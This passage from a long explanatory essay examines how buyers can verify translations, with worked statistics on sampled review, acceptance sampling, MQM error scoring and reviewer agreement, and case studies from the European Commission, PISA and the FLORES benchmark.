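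Group interviews are another option. *Translation method is validity evidence for construct equivalence* (Hawkins, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) studied nine translations of a 44-question health questionnaire. For each translation, one of the questionnaire's developers met for three to four hours with translators, health workers or researchers, and patients or their representatives. The nine translations needed 259 changes, 99 of them because a word or phrase was too complex. A back-translation can easily hide that fault, because a rare word and a common one may have the same English equivalent.

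### Bible consultants and listeners new to the text

Consultants who check Bible translations before publication have long faced a problem like the buyer's, since they often don't know the language. They usually rely on back-translations, as Mathew and Hermjakob (2023) found in *User Study for Improving Tools for Bible Translation*, and question the translators about anything doubtful.

In *Group Consultation*, Funnell (2026) estimates that checking one Bible at 100 verses a day takes 311 days, and recommends checking up to twelve related languages together. In one such session, the consultant Reinier de Blois displayed four translations of each verse together, compared their lengths to see whether anything was missing, then compared their structure and key terms, and asked about whatever did not fit. A manufacturer could do the same with its Swedish, Danish and Norwegian manuals. This would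 probably expose a missing sentence, but not a missing "not" or a mistake that all the translators had made.

Translation teams also read the text to members of the community and ask questions about it. Listeners who know the Bible may answer from memory, so *Overview of Comprehension Checking* recommends including "Uninitiated Native Speakers", who are not believers and have little or no exposure to Scripture. Mathew and Hermjakob interviewed 16 people, mostly working on projects in India, and found that in practice these sessions had little structure and needed rules on how many and what kind of listeners to include.

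In *It's the Little Things!*, Wade (2013) counted 174 changes that came out of one consultant's check of 1 Corinthians in Apal, a language of Papua New Guinea. Only two concerned major errors. One verse says that a builder "will be saved, but only as through fire". The Apal version was close to its model but suggested that the man survived half-burned, so the team added two sentences. Another 33 changes made the text more natural, and many of them would hardly have altered a back-translation. Before the revision, the people checking the text had often looked blank.

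But 18 of the changes restored or corrected small pieces of information, including words such as "all" and "some". A listener who has never seen the original cannot tell that such a word is missing.

### When one language version is harder

So many students take international school tests that a translation fault can show up in the statistics. PISA, the best-known, tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Arffman (2013) explains in *Problems and Issues in Translating International Educational Achievement Tests* that its translations have to be accurate and as difficult as the original. If an English question repeats a word from the passage and the Finnish question uses a synonym, the question is harder for Finnish students.

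Comparing the share of correct answers in each country is not enough, because one country's students may simply be better. Statisticians instead compare students who did equally well on the rest of the test. A question that is still harder in one language shows *differential item functioning*. Suppose 600 students answer a question in each language, with these invented results:

| Score on the other questions | Correct in English | Correct in Finnish |
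|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 of 300 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Middle | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| High | 90 of 100 (90%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| All students | 300 of 600 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |

At each of the three ability levels, the Finnish students do 20 percentage points worse on the question than the English-speaking students. The question looks equally hard overall only because more of the Finnish students are strong. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, a standard summary, combines the three levels into a single figure, which would be 1 if the question were equally hard in both languages. Here it is about 2.9, meaning that the odds of a correct answer are nearly three times as high in English. A question can also be too easy in one language, for example if the word for "hexagon" literally means "six-sided figure".

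PISA finds some questions that work differently in one group than in others. For the 2022 tests, the OECD, which runs PISA, charted how many mathematics questions didn't fit the common difficulty values in each country and language group, and gave those questions separate values for the groups concerned. This makes the scores fairer but doesn't correct any faulty wording the students saw, so it wouldn't help with a translated manual, which has no scores to adjust.

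The statistics also do not show the cause, which may be a mistranslation or a topic that one country's schools do not teach. People who can read the question have to identify it. According to *Research on PISA*, a panel that looked for translation errors in 138 questions from the Mexican version of PISA 2006 included teachers, translators, a linguist, a test developer and a measurement specialist.

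A fault that runs through the whole translation is harder to detect. If stiff Finnish makes every question more difficult, total scores fall and the students just look weaker. Elosua and Hambleton note that many test makers skip the statistics for lack of time or money. The buyer of a manual is also unlikely to find 600 farmers who will take a test.

### What readers cannot notice

A farmer who reads that the tractor's power supply "may be connected" has no reason to object. Someone can find the error only by asking the farmer to explain the manual's instructions on the power supply and comparing the answer with the English.

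So the result depends on which questions the buyer asks. A hundred questions about randomly chosen sentences of the Finnish manual would have only about a one-in-four chance of covering any of its ten dangerous errors. The buyer can do much better by reading the English manual and asking about the sentences where a mistake could hurt someone. If there are 300 of them and each question takes two minutes, that is ten hours per reader.

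Experienced readers may answer from what they already know instead of from the translation. A farmer who has wired many trailers may answer that you disconnect the power, even if the translation doesn't say so. Brislin's requirement that readers point to the place in the text would reveal the omission. So would testing a novice, who is also the person most likely to get hurt.

### Coached readers and leaked questions

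A vendor that organizes the test can choose the readers, and may pick someone who already knows about the text, such as a native Finnish-speaking farmer whose brother-in-law translated the manual and has discussed it with him. The people who made the translation also often help judge the answers, even when no one intends to bias the test. In *Linguistic validation of translation of the self-assessment goal achievement (saga) questionnaire*, the team that evaluated the patients' interviews included the original translators. Translators can help fix a bad sentence, but they also have a reason to blame the patient for misunderstanding it.

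The questions can leak, or may be public from the start. Bible Translation Tools, in its *Introduction to Translation Questions*, offers translators a free set of questions and suggested answers for checking their own drafts. These help an honest translator, but a buyer who used them as an acceptance test would mostly learn whether the vendor had looked them up. A leak does less harm if the questions cover every sentence where a mistranslation would be dangerous, because a vendor that prepares for all of them has to translate those sentences correctly or coach the test readers.

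Questions that are too easy are harder to object to because they can sound relevant. Most people would correctly answer "Should you disconnect the power before working on the wiring?" without opening the manual. The buyer can find such questions by putting the whole list to a few Finns who haven't read the manual, and drop any question they answer correctly.

The readers will answer in Finnish, so the buyer also needs an interpreter, and an interpreter who works for the vendor can make the answers sound better in English. A practical task avoids that problem if the buyer recruits the farmers and a mechanic watches what they do. The vendor's easiest way to pass with a poor translation is then to find out which chapter the farmers will use and translate that one carefully.

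## Review of a sample by an independent linguist

A reviewer who reads both languages can compare the Finnish sentence about the tractor's lights with the English one and see that "ei" ("not") is missing. This doesn't depend on a back-translation preserving the error or a farmer noticing it. But the buyer cannot judge the reviewer's work any better than the translator's, and often pays for a review of only some of the pages.

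### Who the reviewer works for

ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services, requires a vendor to have a second person compare every translation with the source text before delivery. This person reads the whole manual, which is more than most buyers will pay for, but works for the vendor. Careful revision is slow, and the vendor has little reason to spend time on errors that the buyer will never notice and complain about. Strandvik (2017), quality manager of the European Commission's translation department, writes in *Evaluation of outsourced translations* that the department allowed 40% as much time for revising a page as for translating it. A vendor in a hurry can skip revision without the buyer seeing any difference in the file. The Commission's contracts require vendors to revise the whole text so that it is usable on delivery, but its staff still received some translations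 that needed correcting throughout.

A reviewer hired by the buyer has no reason to protect the vendor, but does want to be hired again. A report that lists no errors can make it look as if the reviewer did no work, which gives the reviewer some incentive to list a few. A reviewer who also sells translations might win the vendor's contract by writing an unfavorable report.

The manufacturer could also ask a colleague in Finland, such as the dealer in Tampere. The dealer knows what farmers call the parts of a hay rake and will have to take their calls if the manual is confusing. But the dealer is not a linguist, the review is unpaid extra work, and a busy dealer may check only whether the Finnish reads well. A dealer who needs the manual before selling the new model also has a reason to approve it quickly.

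### How much a sample misses

At the Commission's rate, reviewing all 200 pages of the Finnish manual would take as long as translating 80 of them. The manufacturer would have to pay for a full review in every language, so it may have only a 10% sample reviewed, which is 20 pages or 5,000 words.

Suppose the buyer picks those pages at random and, optimistically, that the reviewer finds every serious error on them. Each of the manual's ten serious errors then has a 90% chance of being on a page the reviewer doesn't read. If the errors are scattered independently, the chance that the sample misses all ten, and the buyer gets a clean report on a manual that could injure someone, is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

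To bring that chance down to 5%, the sample has to be a fraction *f* of the manual such that (1 − *f*)¹⁰ = 0.05. This gives about 26%, or 52 pages. The same calculation for other numbers of errors shows how poorly samples deal with rare ones:

| Serious errors in the manual | Chance that a 10% sample misses them all | Chance that a 26% sample misses them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 74% |
| 5 | 59% | 22% |
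| 10 | 35% | 5% |
| 30 | 4% | about 0.01% |

If a translated manual contains a single serious error, a random 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of catching the error, the buyer would need a review of 95% of the manual, and reviewing all of it would cost little more.

One error found in a 10% sample is evidence of about ten in the whole text. A 10% sample of this manual will contain one of its ten errors on average. Buyers can easily overlook this and send the manual to the printer once the vendor has corrected that one error, leaving the other nine in the text.

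A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the manual had 30 serious errors, a 10% sample would miss all of them only about 4% of the time, so a clean report makes 30 or more errors implausible. If the manual had 20, the sample would miss all of them about 12% of the time, so 20 errors remain plausible. The *rule of three* is a statistical shortcut for this calculation. If something does not occur in *n* trials, the upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For a sample of 5,000 words with no errors, that limit is 3 per 5,000 words, or 30 in the whole manual. A buyer who has had good work from the vendor before can reasonably guess that the number is much lower.

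The limit of 30 applies to a clean 10% sample of any text, because the calculation uses only the fraction sampled. That may be tolerable for a book, but a buyer learns almost nothing from a clean 10% sample of a four-page safety leaflet, which is less than half a page. Strandvik asks whether a 10% sample is reliable and whether 20% would be more so, and notes that empirical evidence is lacking. The answer depends partly on how long the document is and how many errors the buyer can accept.

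The buyer can do better than a random sample by reading the English and picking out the sentences where a mistake could hurt someone. If there are 300 of these, at 15 words each, they come to about 4,500 words, which is less than the random sample. A reviewer who checks all of them will probably see most of the ten errors. Some may still be missed, because a mistranslation can make a harmless sentence dangerous, for example by turning "grease the chain weekly" into "grease the chain while it is running". It therefore makes sense to check a few random pages from the rest of the manual too.

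### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers who buy bolts by the million face the same problem and use *acceptance sampling*. Buyer and vendor agree on a sample size and an *acceptance number*, which is the largest number of faulty items in the sample at which the buyer will still accept the delivery. The vendor risks having a good delivery rejected because the sample happened to include its few faults, and the buyer risks accepting a bad delivery because the sample happened to include too few of its faults. ISO 2859-1 is a standard set of sampling plans, and Strandvik reports that some translation buyers use it.

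For the Finnish manual, the items could be pages, with a page counting as faulty if it has a serious error. Suppose a careful vendor delivers a manual with two faulty pages and a careless one delivers a manual with ten:

| Pages sampled | Faulty pages allowed | Chance of accepting the careful vendor's manual | Chance of accepting the careless vendor's manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 81% | 34% |
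| 20 | 1 | 99% | 74% |
| 52 | 0 | 55% | 5% |
| 52 | 1 | 93% | 22% |

(The 34% differs slightly from the 35% above because the sample here is exactly 20 of 200 pages.)

With a 20-page sample, a buyer who allows no faulty pages will reject the careful vendor's manual about one time in five, while a buyer who allows one will accept the careless vendor's manual three times in four. Changing the acceptance number reduces one risk but increases the other. A larger sample can reduce both, as the first and last rows show.

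Acceptance sampling suits bolts because a factory can usually tolerate one bad bolt in a hundred. But the careful vendor's delivery also had one faulty page in a hundred, and either of those two faulty pages could injure an operator. The method is therefore better at telling careful vendors from careless ones over many deliveries than at showing that one manual is safe. The Commission's attempts at industrial sampling have not given satisfactory results, and Strandvik calls them "problematic".

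All these figures assume that the errors are scattered, but real errors often come in clusters, for example when a translator gets tired or the vendor gives the last chapter to someone cheaper. If all ten errors are on one page, a random sample of 20 pages misses them 90% of the time instead of 35%. The sample still contains one error on average, but only because it includes all ten errors the other 10% of the time.

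Clusters of errors are a good reason not to sample one long passage. If a bad translator did one 20-page chapter, a reviewer who reads one chapter of that length has about a one-in-ten chance of getting the bad one. Twenty pages scattered through the manual will include at least one page from it about 89% of the time. That page may have no serious error, but a bad translator's clumsy sentences and small slips tend to appear throughout, and they should prompt the reviewer to ask for more of the chapter. The buyer can also ask the vendor which translator did which section and sample pages from each translator's work. The drawback of scattered pages is that the reviewer may not notice when a component has one name in chapter 2 and another in chapter 7.

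### The European Commission's 10% sample

The European Commission works in 24 languages and has staff translators for all of them. In 2017 it had about 1,500 of these translators, and vendors supplied about a third of the more than two million pages translated a year. In-house translators revised a 10% sample of each outsourced translation and gave it one of five marks, from "very good" (10 points) to "unacceptable" (0). The mark moved the vendor up or down a ranking that influenced who got the next jobs.

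Under the contract from July 2012 to July 2016, almost 95% of the translations received a mark of "very good" or "good". The Commission's translators still did further checks on two thirds of the outsourced pages. The department wanted to know why its staff were spending time on texts they had just marked as usable.

Strandvik gives several reasons. For some documents, such as draft legislation, language departments did not dare to rely on a spot check. The marks were also too generous. The department allowed evaluators only 10% of the time it would take to translate a page, although revising one properly took 40%, so a thorough evaluator fell behind. Some evaluators read the sample less carefully and gave the vendor the benefit of the doubt. Others marked a translation as "good" because it was a useful starting point, even if the whole text then needed correcting. Some gave good marks because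 they sympathized with freelancers, whose working conditions they assumed were worse than their own.

These evaluators were professional translators with permanent employers. None of them worked for the vendors or had anything obvious to gain from leniency, yet their marks were little help in deciding which texts the Commission could publish unchecked. The Commission's staff noticed the problem by reading the translations, which the manufacturer of the hay rake could not have done.

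Under the guidelines that the Commission adopted in 2016, the evaluation is mainly a step towards paying the vendor rather than a guarantee of the whole text. A poor mark now tends to lead to wider checks, while speeches and binding legislation may get a full revision whatever the mark. A small group of validators also compares all the marks for consistency, but they don't redo the evaluations, so they may not notice that an evaluator hurried. The European Court of Justice's translation department revises every outsourced judgment in full because judgments have legal effects.

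Outsourcing has continued at about the same level. Vendors produced 36% of the department's output in 2025, and in-house staff still check and evaluate their work, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *Key figures for 2025* gives a total of 2,499,000 pages, so vendors produced roughly 900,000.

### FLORES-200 and its audit

Meta, the owner of Facebook, used sampled review to accept translations into far more languages than its staff could read. Its FLORES-200 benchmark, which researchers use to test machine translation systems, contains 3,001 English sentences from Wikimedia sites, professionally translated into some 200 languages. The sentences average 21 words, so each translation covers about 63,000 words of English.

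The procedure in *No Language Left Behind* (2022) has many of the safeguards a buyer might want. One set of agencies translated the text, and a separate set, with its own native-speaking linguists, reviewed it. The two sides first agreed on spelling, script and borrowed words. All the translators for a language then translated the same 200 sentences, and the reviewers reported on the results before the rest of the work began. At the end, the reviewers checked a 20% sample and calculated a quality score from the errors they found, with a pass mark of 90%. Translators could dispute the findings. Of the 73 languages for which Meta gives statistics, ten needed retranslation, and the work took an average of 119 days per language.

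FLORES-101, the earlier version, had the same pass mark, which Goyal and colleagues chose after pilot experiments. According to *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), a translation that failed went back to the translators with the reviewers' report. Reviewers evaluated the revised translation only if the original had scored below a second, lower threshold.

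*Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) audited four of the FLORES languages. In each language, a native speaker with fluent English checked the first 50 sentences against the English. The FLORES papers don't give the exact formula for their score, so the auditors used two of their own. One grades each sentence by its worst error, and the other subtracts weighted errors per word.

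| Language | Sentences with no error, out of 50 | Critical errors | Score by sentence | Score by errors per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40% | 71% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64% | 86% |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70% | 94% |
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% | 83% |

Only Asante Twi reached 90%, and only by the second formula. Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, did worst. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back on to the pavement to balance the right to protest with the traffic building up. In the Jinghpaw version, people are to move sideways and organize the houses that blocked the way. Another remark described a politician named Ma as "more style than substance". The Japanese translator wrote that Ma looked better in photographs than in real life.

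Either the original reviewers judged the sentences very differently from the auditors, or the first 50 sentences are much worse than the rest. An unlucky sample is not a plausible explanation, because a fifth of the benchmark is about 600 sentences. If only one Jinghpaw sentence in 50 is right, a random sample of that size would contain nearly 590 bad ones.

Some of the disagreement is probably about standards. In South Azerbaijani, the auditor marked spelling errors in 29 of the 50 sentences and complained in particular about a missing invisible character that separates certain letters. Taguchi and colleagues acknowledge that written usage varies. With one auditor per language, it is unclear how much of each score reflects personal taste, but taste does not explain 13 critical errors in 50 Jinghpaw sentences. Qualified reviewers for some languages were hard to find, and Meta's agencies accepted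 people with more general language degrees, or with long commercial experience and no degree. This may have contributed to the errors, though neither paper shows that it did.

Languages beyond these four also have problems. In *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024), Abdulmumin and colleagues corrected the translations into Xitsonga and three other languages, all of which had been through the same kind of review. Even with a separate review agency, a sample twice the size of the Commission's and a score above the pass mark, a buyer in Meta's position can't be sure that the text makes sense.

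### Laws that require human review

American health providers must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. This requirement comes from the regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programs, including discrimination against people with limited English. The emergency department's instruction to "hold the kidney medicine" would probably meet all three conditions. In *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, a lawyer's guide for health providers, Nguyen (2026) expects many healthcare documents to meet at least one.

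This duty was in force on July 20, 2026, the date of eCFR's text of *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. The trade news site Slator reported that an earlier version of the regulations already accepted machine translation only if a qualified translator reviewed and edited it. In October 2025 a federal court struck down only the provisions on gender identity in the current version. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections based on national origin, which include the language rules.

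In July 2026 the department also stopped treating unintended discriminatory effects as violations of Title VI, an older civil rights law. That change applies only to Title VI, according to LeadingAge (2026).

An exception lets hospitals give patients an unreviewed machine translation in an emergency if no translator can check it in time, according to a letter HHS sent to providers in December 2024. Nguyen explains that a translator must still review the translation as soon as practicable, and that the hospital should warn the patient of possible errors.

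Attempts to extend such duties have not yet succeeded. A California bill would have excluded AI without human review from the legal definition of "qualified translator", but a committee held it back on August 13, 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1242*, 2025). In Congress, Senators Andy Kim and Mazie Hirono have introduced a bill that would bar federal agencies from fully replacing qualified translators with AI. It had not become law when the American Translators Association reported on it in August 2026.

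The Section 1557 rule requires review of the translation and does not mention sampling, which makes it stricter than the Commission's practice. But it sets no limit on how many errors the reviewer may overlook. It also does not require the reviewer to be independent, so one vendor could supply a hospital with both the machine translation and its human reviewer. The rule does not apply to a hay rake, so the manufacturer has to protect itself by contract.

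### Known pages and chosen reviewers

A vendor can save its best translator for the pages it expects the reviewer to read. The buyer can prevent this by choosing the pages at random after the vendor has delivered the whole manual. Even if the vendor removes half of the ten serious errors, its chance of a clean report on a 10% sample rises only from 35% to 59%.

After a translation fails, the reviewer has to draw a new random sample of pages. The vendor will correct the errors it is told about, so the same 20 pages would pass a second review even if other pages were still faulty. But each new sample gives a faulty translation another chance to pass by luck. A manual with ten faulty pages passes a strict 20-page check about a third of the time, so a vendor who changes nothing and may try three times has a 71% chance of passing at least once. The buyer can limit the number of attempts, enlarge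 the sample after each failure, or make the vendor pay for a full review.

Vendors often offer to arrange the independent review themselves, and many buyers will gladly accept because they know no Finnish linguists. But even an honest reviewer may know that a harsh report will mean less work from that vendor. The buyer is safer finding and paying the reviewer directly, with a fee that does not depend on the result. A payment for each error would encourage the reviewer to invent errors. A flat fee avoids this problem, but it pays the same for a quick glance as for a careful review, and the Commission's experience suggests that reviewers with too little time become lenient.

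Blind review helps prevent favoritism. The buyer removes the vendor's name from the file and does not tell the vendor who the reviewer is. This works better in languages with many speakers. Strandvik contrasts the German-speaking market of 100 million people with about a million for Estonian and some 450,000 for Maltese. In a market that small, translators of farm machinery manuals, for example, may well recognize each other's style.

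A rival vendor is the opposite kind of bad reviewer, because it gains from making the translation look bad. It can do this without lying, since many choices in translation are neither right nor wrong. Strandvik, following the translation scholar Anthony Pym, calls these non-binary and thinks that most quality issues are of this type. A reviewer who wants the contract can list sixty of them as errors, each with a plausible explanation, and the buyer will think the translation is bad. Hiding the current vendor's name helps little, since the rival wants the work whoever has it now. The buyer can state in advance that the reviewer will not get the contract, and can require every reported error to come with the English sentence, a literal English version of the Finnish, and the harm the error could do. The buyer can then understand a serious complaint, such as "The manual permits work with the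 power on", and recognize when the others are only about style.

Vendor and reviewer will still disagree about some errors, and the buyer can send those to an arbitrator, as with a disputed back-translation. Agreeing on a glossary and spelling beforehand, as Meta's agencies did, leaves fewer disputes to settle. If the arbitrator rejects most of the reviewer's disputed errors, the reviewer is probably padding the report, and if the arbitrator upholds nearly all of them, the vendor is probably stalling. But the arbitrator sees only errors that the reviewer has reported, so arbitration won't expose a reviewer who skims the pages and reports nothing.

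## Scoring a translation by counting its errors

Suppose the reviewer of the Finnish manual reports eight errors. The buyer still has to decide whether eight is too many, and whether a missing "not" counts for more than a missing comma. An *error score* is a way to decide both. The reviewer gives each error a type and a severity. A formula converts these into penalty points and divides the total by the length of the text, and the contract sets a pass mark. Translation companies call this practice *linguistic quality assurance* (LQA).

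### From fixed weights to MQM

SAE J2450, a scheme from the car industry, gives each category of error a fixed weight and adds up the penalties (Gladkoff, Han and Gasova, 2025, *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*). The Localization Industry Standards Association (LISA), a defunct trade body, had its own scheme, which companies often modified. MQM, which came out of an EU-funded project in 2014, borrows most heavily from the LISA model, according to *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework* (Mariana, Cox and Melby, 2015).

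MQM provides a common list of error types, but its users choose which types to count, how to weight them and where to set the pass mark. The online tutorial *Preliminary Stage* explains that no single set of weights suits everybody because an error that is critical in one project may be minor in another. For example, a reversed warning about wiring is critical in a machinery manual but might hardly matter in a novel.

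ISO's *Translation services* (2024), better known as ISO 5060, gives guidance on the same approach. It uses error types and penalty points to produce a score and a rating, and covers only evaluation by people. Its error types match MQM's top level, according to Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality*.

### Types, severities and points

MQM sorts errors into seven broad types: accuracy, terminology, linguistic conventions such as grammar and spelling, style, local conventions such as date formats, suitability for the audience, and layout. Each type has subtypes, such as mistranslation, omission and addition under accuracy. One reviewer might call the missing "ei" an omission and another a mistranslation, but this affects the score only if the buyer has given the two subtypes different weights.

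Severity matters much more. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, set out the usual four levels on behalf of the MQM Council, the volunteer group that develops the scheme:

| Severity | Points | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | A matter of preference, or an error that is not the translator's fault |
| Minor | 1 | Limited effect on how well people can use or understand the text |
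| Major | 5 | Serious effect on understanding or use, for example through a change of meaning |
| Critical | 25 | The whole text is unfit for its purpose, or the error could cause serious harm |

The penalty for one error is its severity points times the weight of its type, which is 1 unless the buyer chooses otherwise. The sum over all errors is the *penalty total*. The *evaluated word count* is the number of words the reviewer checked, usually counted in the source text. The raw score is then:

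> raw score = 100 − 100 × penalty total ÷ evaluated word count

Suppose the reviewer checks 5,000 words of the manual and finds six minor errors and two major ones. That makes 6 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 16 points, and the raw score is 100 − 100 × 16 ÷ 5,000 = 99.68. If the pass mark is 99, the translation passes easily. The sample may contain up to 50 points, and this has bad consequences:

| Errors in 5,000 words | Penalty total | Raw score | Result at a pass mark of 99 |
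|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minor, 2 major | 16 | 99.68 | Pass |
| 6 minor, 2 major, 1 critical | 41 | 99.18 | Pass |
| 2 critical | 50 | 99.00 | Pass |
| 6 minor, 2 major, 2 critical | 66 | 98.68 | Fail |

The translation in the second row passes even though its critical error could be one that lets an operator work on the wiring with the power connected. It would still pass with two such errors if the rest of the sample were perfect.

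Scoring the whole manual works no better. If the reviewer finds all ten critical errors in the 50,000 words and nothing else is wrong, the errors add up to 250 penalty points and the raw score is 99.5. Lommel and colleagues give 99.5 as a pass mark that a buyer of legal translations might choose, so a manual with ten dangerous sentences would pass even by that standard.

Lommel and colleagues report that many quality systems fail any translation with a critical error, whatever its score. A buyer of safety instructions should insist on this rule, because accurate sentences elsewhere don't make up for a mistranslated wiring instruction.

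### Putting the pass mark where people can read it

Raw scores crowd together just below 100, and a buyer may not realize that 99.68 is much better than 99.18. Pass marks differ too. Lommel and colleagues contrast the legal buyer's 99.5 with 97.2 for technical help that users write for each other. The *calibrated* score stretches the scale so that every kind of text can have the same round pass mark, such as 90. The buyer first decides how many penalty points are acceptable in 1,000 words:

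> calibrated score = 100 − penalty points per 1,000 words × (100 − pass mark) ÷ acceptable points per 1,000 words

If the buyer accepts 10 points per 1,000 words and sets the pass mark at 90, the sample with 16 points has 3.2 points per 1,000 words and scores 96.8. With the critical error, it has 8.2 points per 1,000 words and scores 91.8. Both versions still pass, because 10 points per 1,000 words is the same limit as a raw score of 99. If a stricter buyer accepted only 5 points per 1,000 words, the scores would be 93.6 and 83.6, and the second would fail. Calibration makes scores easier to read, but whether a translation passes still depends on how many points the buyer accepts.

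### Why longer texts get less allowance

Both formulas are linear, so they allow twice as many errors in a text twice as long. One large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that this did not match its evaluators' judgment. The evaluators would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation, but they would fail a seven-page sample for three or four, although the formula allowed seven.

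Lommel and colleagues proposed replacing the straight line with a logarithmic curve, which they fitted with a spreadsheet. Gladkoff and two colleagues have since revised the formula so that the curve starts at zero errors for zero words. The number of acceptable points in a sample of *x* words is now:

> E(*x*) = *a* ln(1 + *bx*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *a* sets how generous the buyer is overall, and *b* sets how quickly the curve flattens. Two answers from the buyer are enough to fix both numbers. In the paper's example, a buyer who accepts 5 points in 1,000 words and 2 points in 250 words gets *a* = 3.688 and *b* = 0.00288. Doubling *a* gives a curve for the manufacturer, who accepts 10 points in 1,000 words:

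| Words checked | Points allowed by the linear rule | Points allowed by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 25 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 37 |

On the curve, the 5,000-word sample with 16 points passes and the one with 41 points fails. Buyers still need a separate rule that fails any sample with a critical error, because a 10,000-word sample with one critical error and no other errors again just passes.

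The evidence for the curve comes from quality managers at three large organizations. Gladkoff and colleagues asked them how many minor errors they would accept in texts of various lengths. They asked about the lengths in random order and told the managers not to calculate. One set of answers was 2 errors in two pages, 5 in five pages, and only 8 in twenty pages. A logarithmic curve accounted for about 94% of the variation in those answers, while a straight line through zero accounted for 4%.

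The answers come from only three organizations and describe how managers feel about errors. The managers may well be right that readers lose patience when they keep finding mistakes. But an operator who opens the manual only to look up the wiring reads one page, and is in no more danger if the manual is long.

### Three ranges of sample size

The formulas also have limits at the short end. Lommel and colleagues divide samples into three ranges, and the 2025 revision puts the boundaries at about 250 and 3,000 words:

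- Below 250 words, an error score is too uncertain to use. The buyer has to fall back on acceptance sampling.
- From 250 to 3,000 words, the linear formula works if the sample is close to the length for which the buyer set the limit. A limit set for 1,000 words stays within 20% of the example curve only between 579 and 1,460 words.
- Above 3,000 words, the buyer needs the curve.

In 2024 the middle range ended at about 5,000 words, which put the sample in the worked example at its edge. The same sample now falls well within the top range.

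Scores are least reliable when the sample is a single sentence. One minor error in a 15-word sentence gives a raw score of 93.3, and one critical error gives −66.7. If a translation has five minor errors per 1,000 words, about 93% of its 15-word sentences have no error and score 100, while nearly all the others score below a pass mark of 99. A buyer can learn little about the whole translation from either result. A stable score needs a sample of more than 200 sentences, or 3,400 words, according to earlier work by Gladkoff that Lommel and colleagues cite.

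Their other reason is that linguists disagree about individual sentences, including where an error begins, what type it is and how severe it is. Lommel and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of language and think that trained reviewers come to agree on longer samples. Individual disagreements would then partly cancel out, as long as reviewers are too harsh about as often as they are too lenient.

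### How far reviewers agree

Some reviewers are consistently harsher than others. In the early study by Mariana and colleagues, nine people with good French and no training in translation scored student translations of a 144-word news story, and a student's mark depended on who gave it. After adjustment for which translations each person had received, the raters' average marks ranged from 4.0 to 8.1 on a scale of 0 to 9. The statistic for differences between raters was 0.97, where 0 would mean that they were interchangeable, and Mariana and colleagues call them "reliably different".

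Two graders certified by the American Translators Association (ATA) also marked one of the translations. Their marks, converted to MQM scores, were 66.9% and 58.3%. Mariana and colleagues consider these very similar, but the two graders had not marked the same errors. The text was also much shorter than the 250-word minimum that Melby and his co-authors later set in the 2024 paper, so the study probably understates how well MQM can work.

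Professionals with more text still disagree a lot. For *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had translators who regularly do MQM reviews mark errors in machine-translated news. The researchers compared the marks using F1, which is 1 if two people mark exactly the same characters and 0 if their marks don't overlap. Two reviewers of the same text scored between 0.31 and 0.35.

The reviewers then checked some texts again with the earlier marks in place, without knowing who had made them. Even reviewers who unknowingly got their own marks back added 30% more errors in Chinese–English and 41% more in English–German, and deleted about a tenth of the old ones. If the new errors were as serious as the old, the sample with 16 points would have between 19 and 21 after a second review. The limit on the curve is 20, so the verdict could depend on whether the reviewer had time to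 read the sample twice.

Agreement between reviewers rose after the second pass, but only to 0.39 at best. Some reviewers also trusted the existing marks too much. When Riley and colleagues added false error marks to correct passages, most reviewers deleted most of them, but one reviewer left 79% of them in place.

In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured how well reviewers agreed on scores as well as on error marks. On translations from English into German and from Chinese into English, agreement on MQM scores was well below 0.667, the level researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. F1 for the marks was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones, even though any overlap between two marks counted as a match. For passages without errors it was only 0.10, so if one reviewer found no errors, that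 was little indication of whether a second would find any. The passages were long, which gave reviewers more chances to disagree, and Almaghout and colleagues concede that 0.667 may be unrealistic for this task.

Almaghout and colleagues also had professional reviewers score translations in 70 language pairs. In English–Hindi and English–Thai, agreement between two rounds of review was close to zero or negative, which is no better than chance. Agreement with a language model was much higher for one round than for the other, and the researchers suspect that one round was faulty. A buyer who had paid for only that round would have received a list of errors and a score that looked normal.

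The most favorable recent figures come from *LQM* (2026), a study of a variant of MQM. Its reviewers mostly found errors in the same places, with an F1 of 0.82 for overlapping marks. They agreed less on how severe those errors were, scoring 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.68 for broad error type.

Reviewers often disagree about how severe an error is, which is a problem for the buyer because severity has the largest effect on the score. The same error counts five times as much if a reviewer rates it major instead of minor. The rule that a critical error fails the job protects the buyer from a translation that reverses the meaning of a warning, but it also makes the result depend on whether the reviewer rates an error critical.

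### Disputes over severity

Vendors can usually contest a reviewer's findings, and should be able to, since reviewers make mistakes. The sample with 66 points, for example, fails with a score of 98.68. If the vendor persuades the reviewer that one of the two critical errors is only major, the total falls to 46 and the score rises to 99.08, so the Finnish translation passes without being changed.

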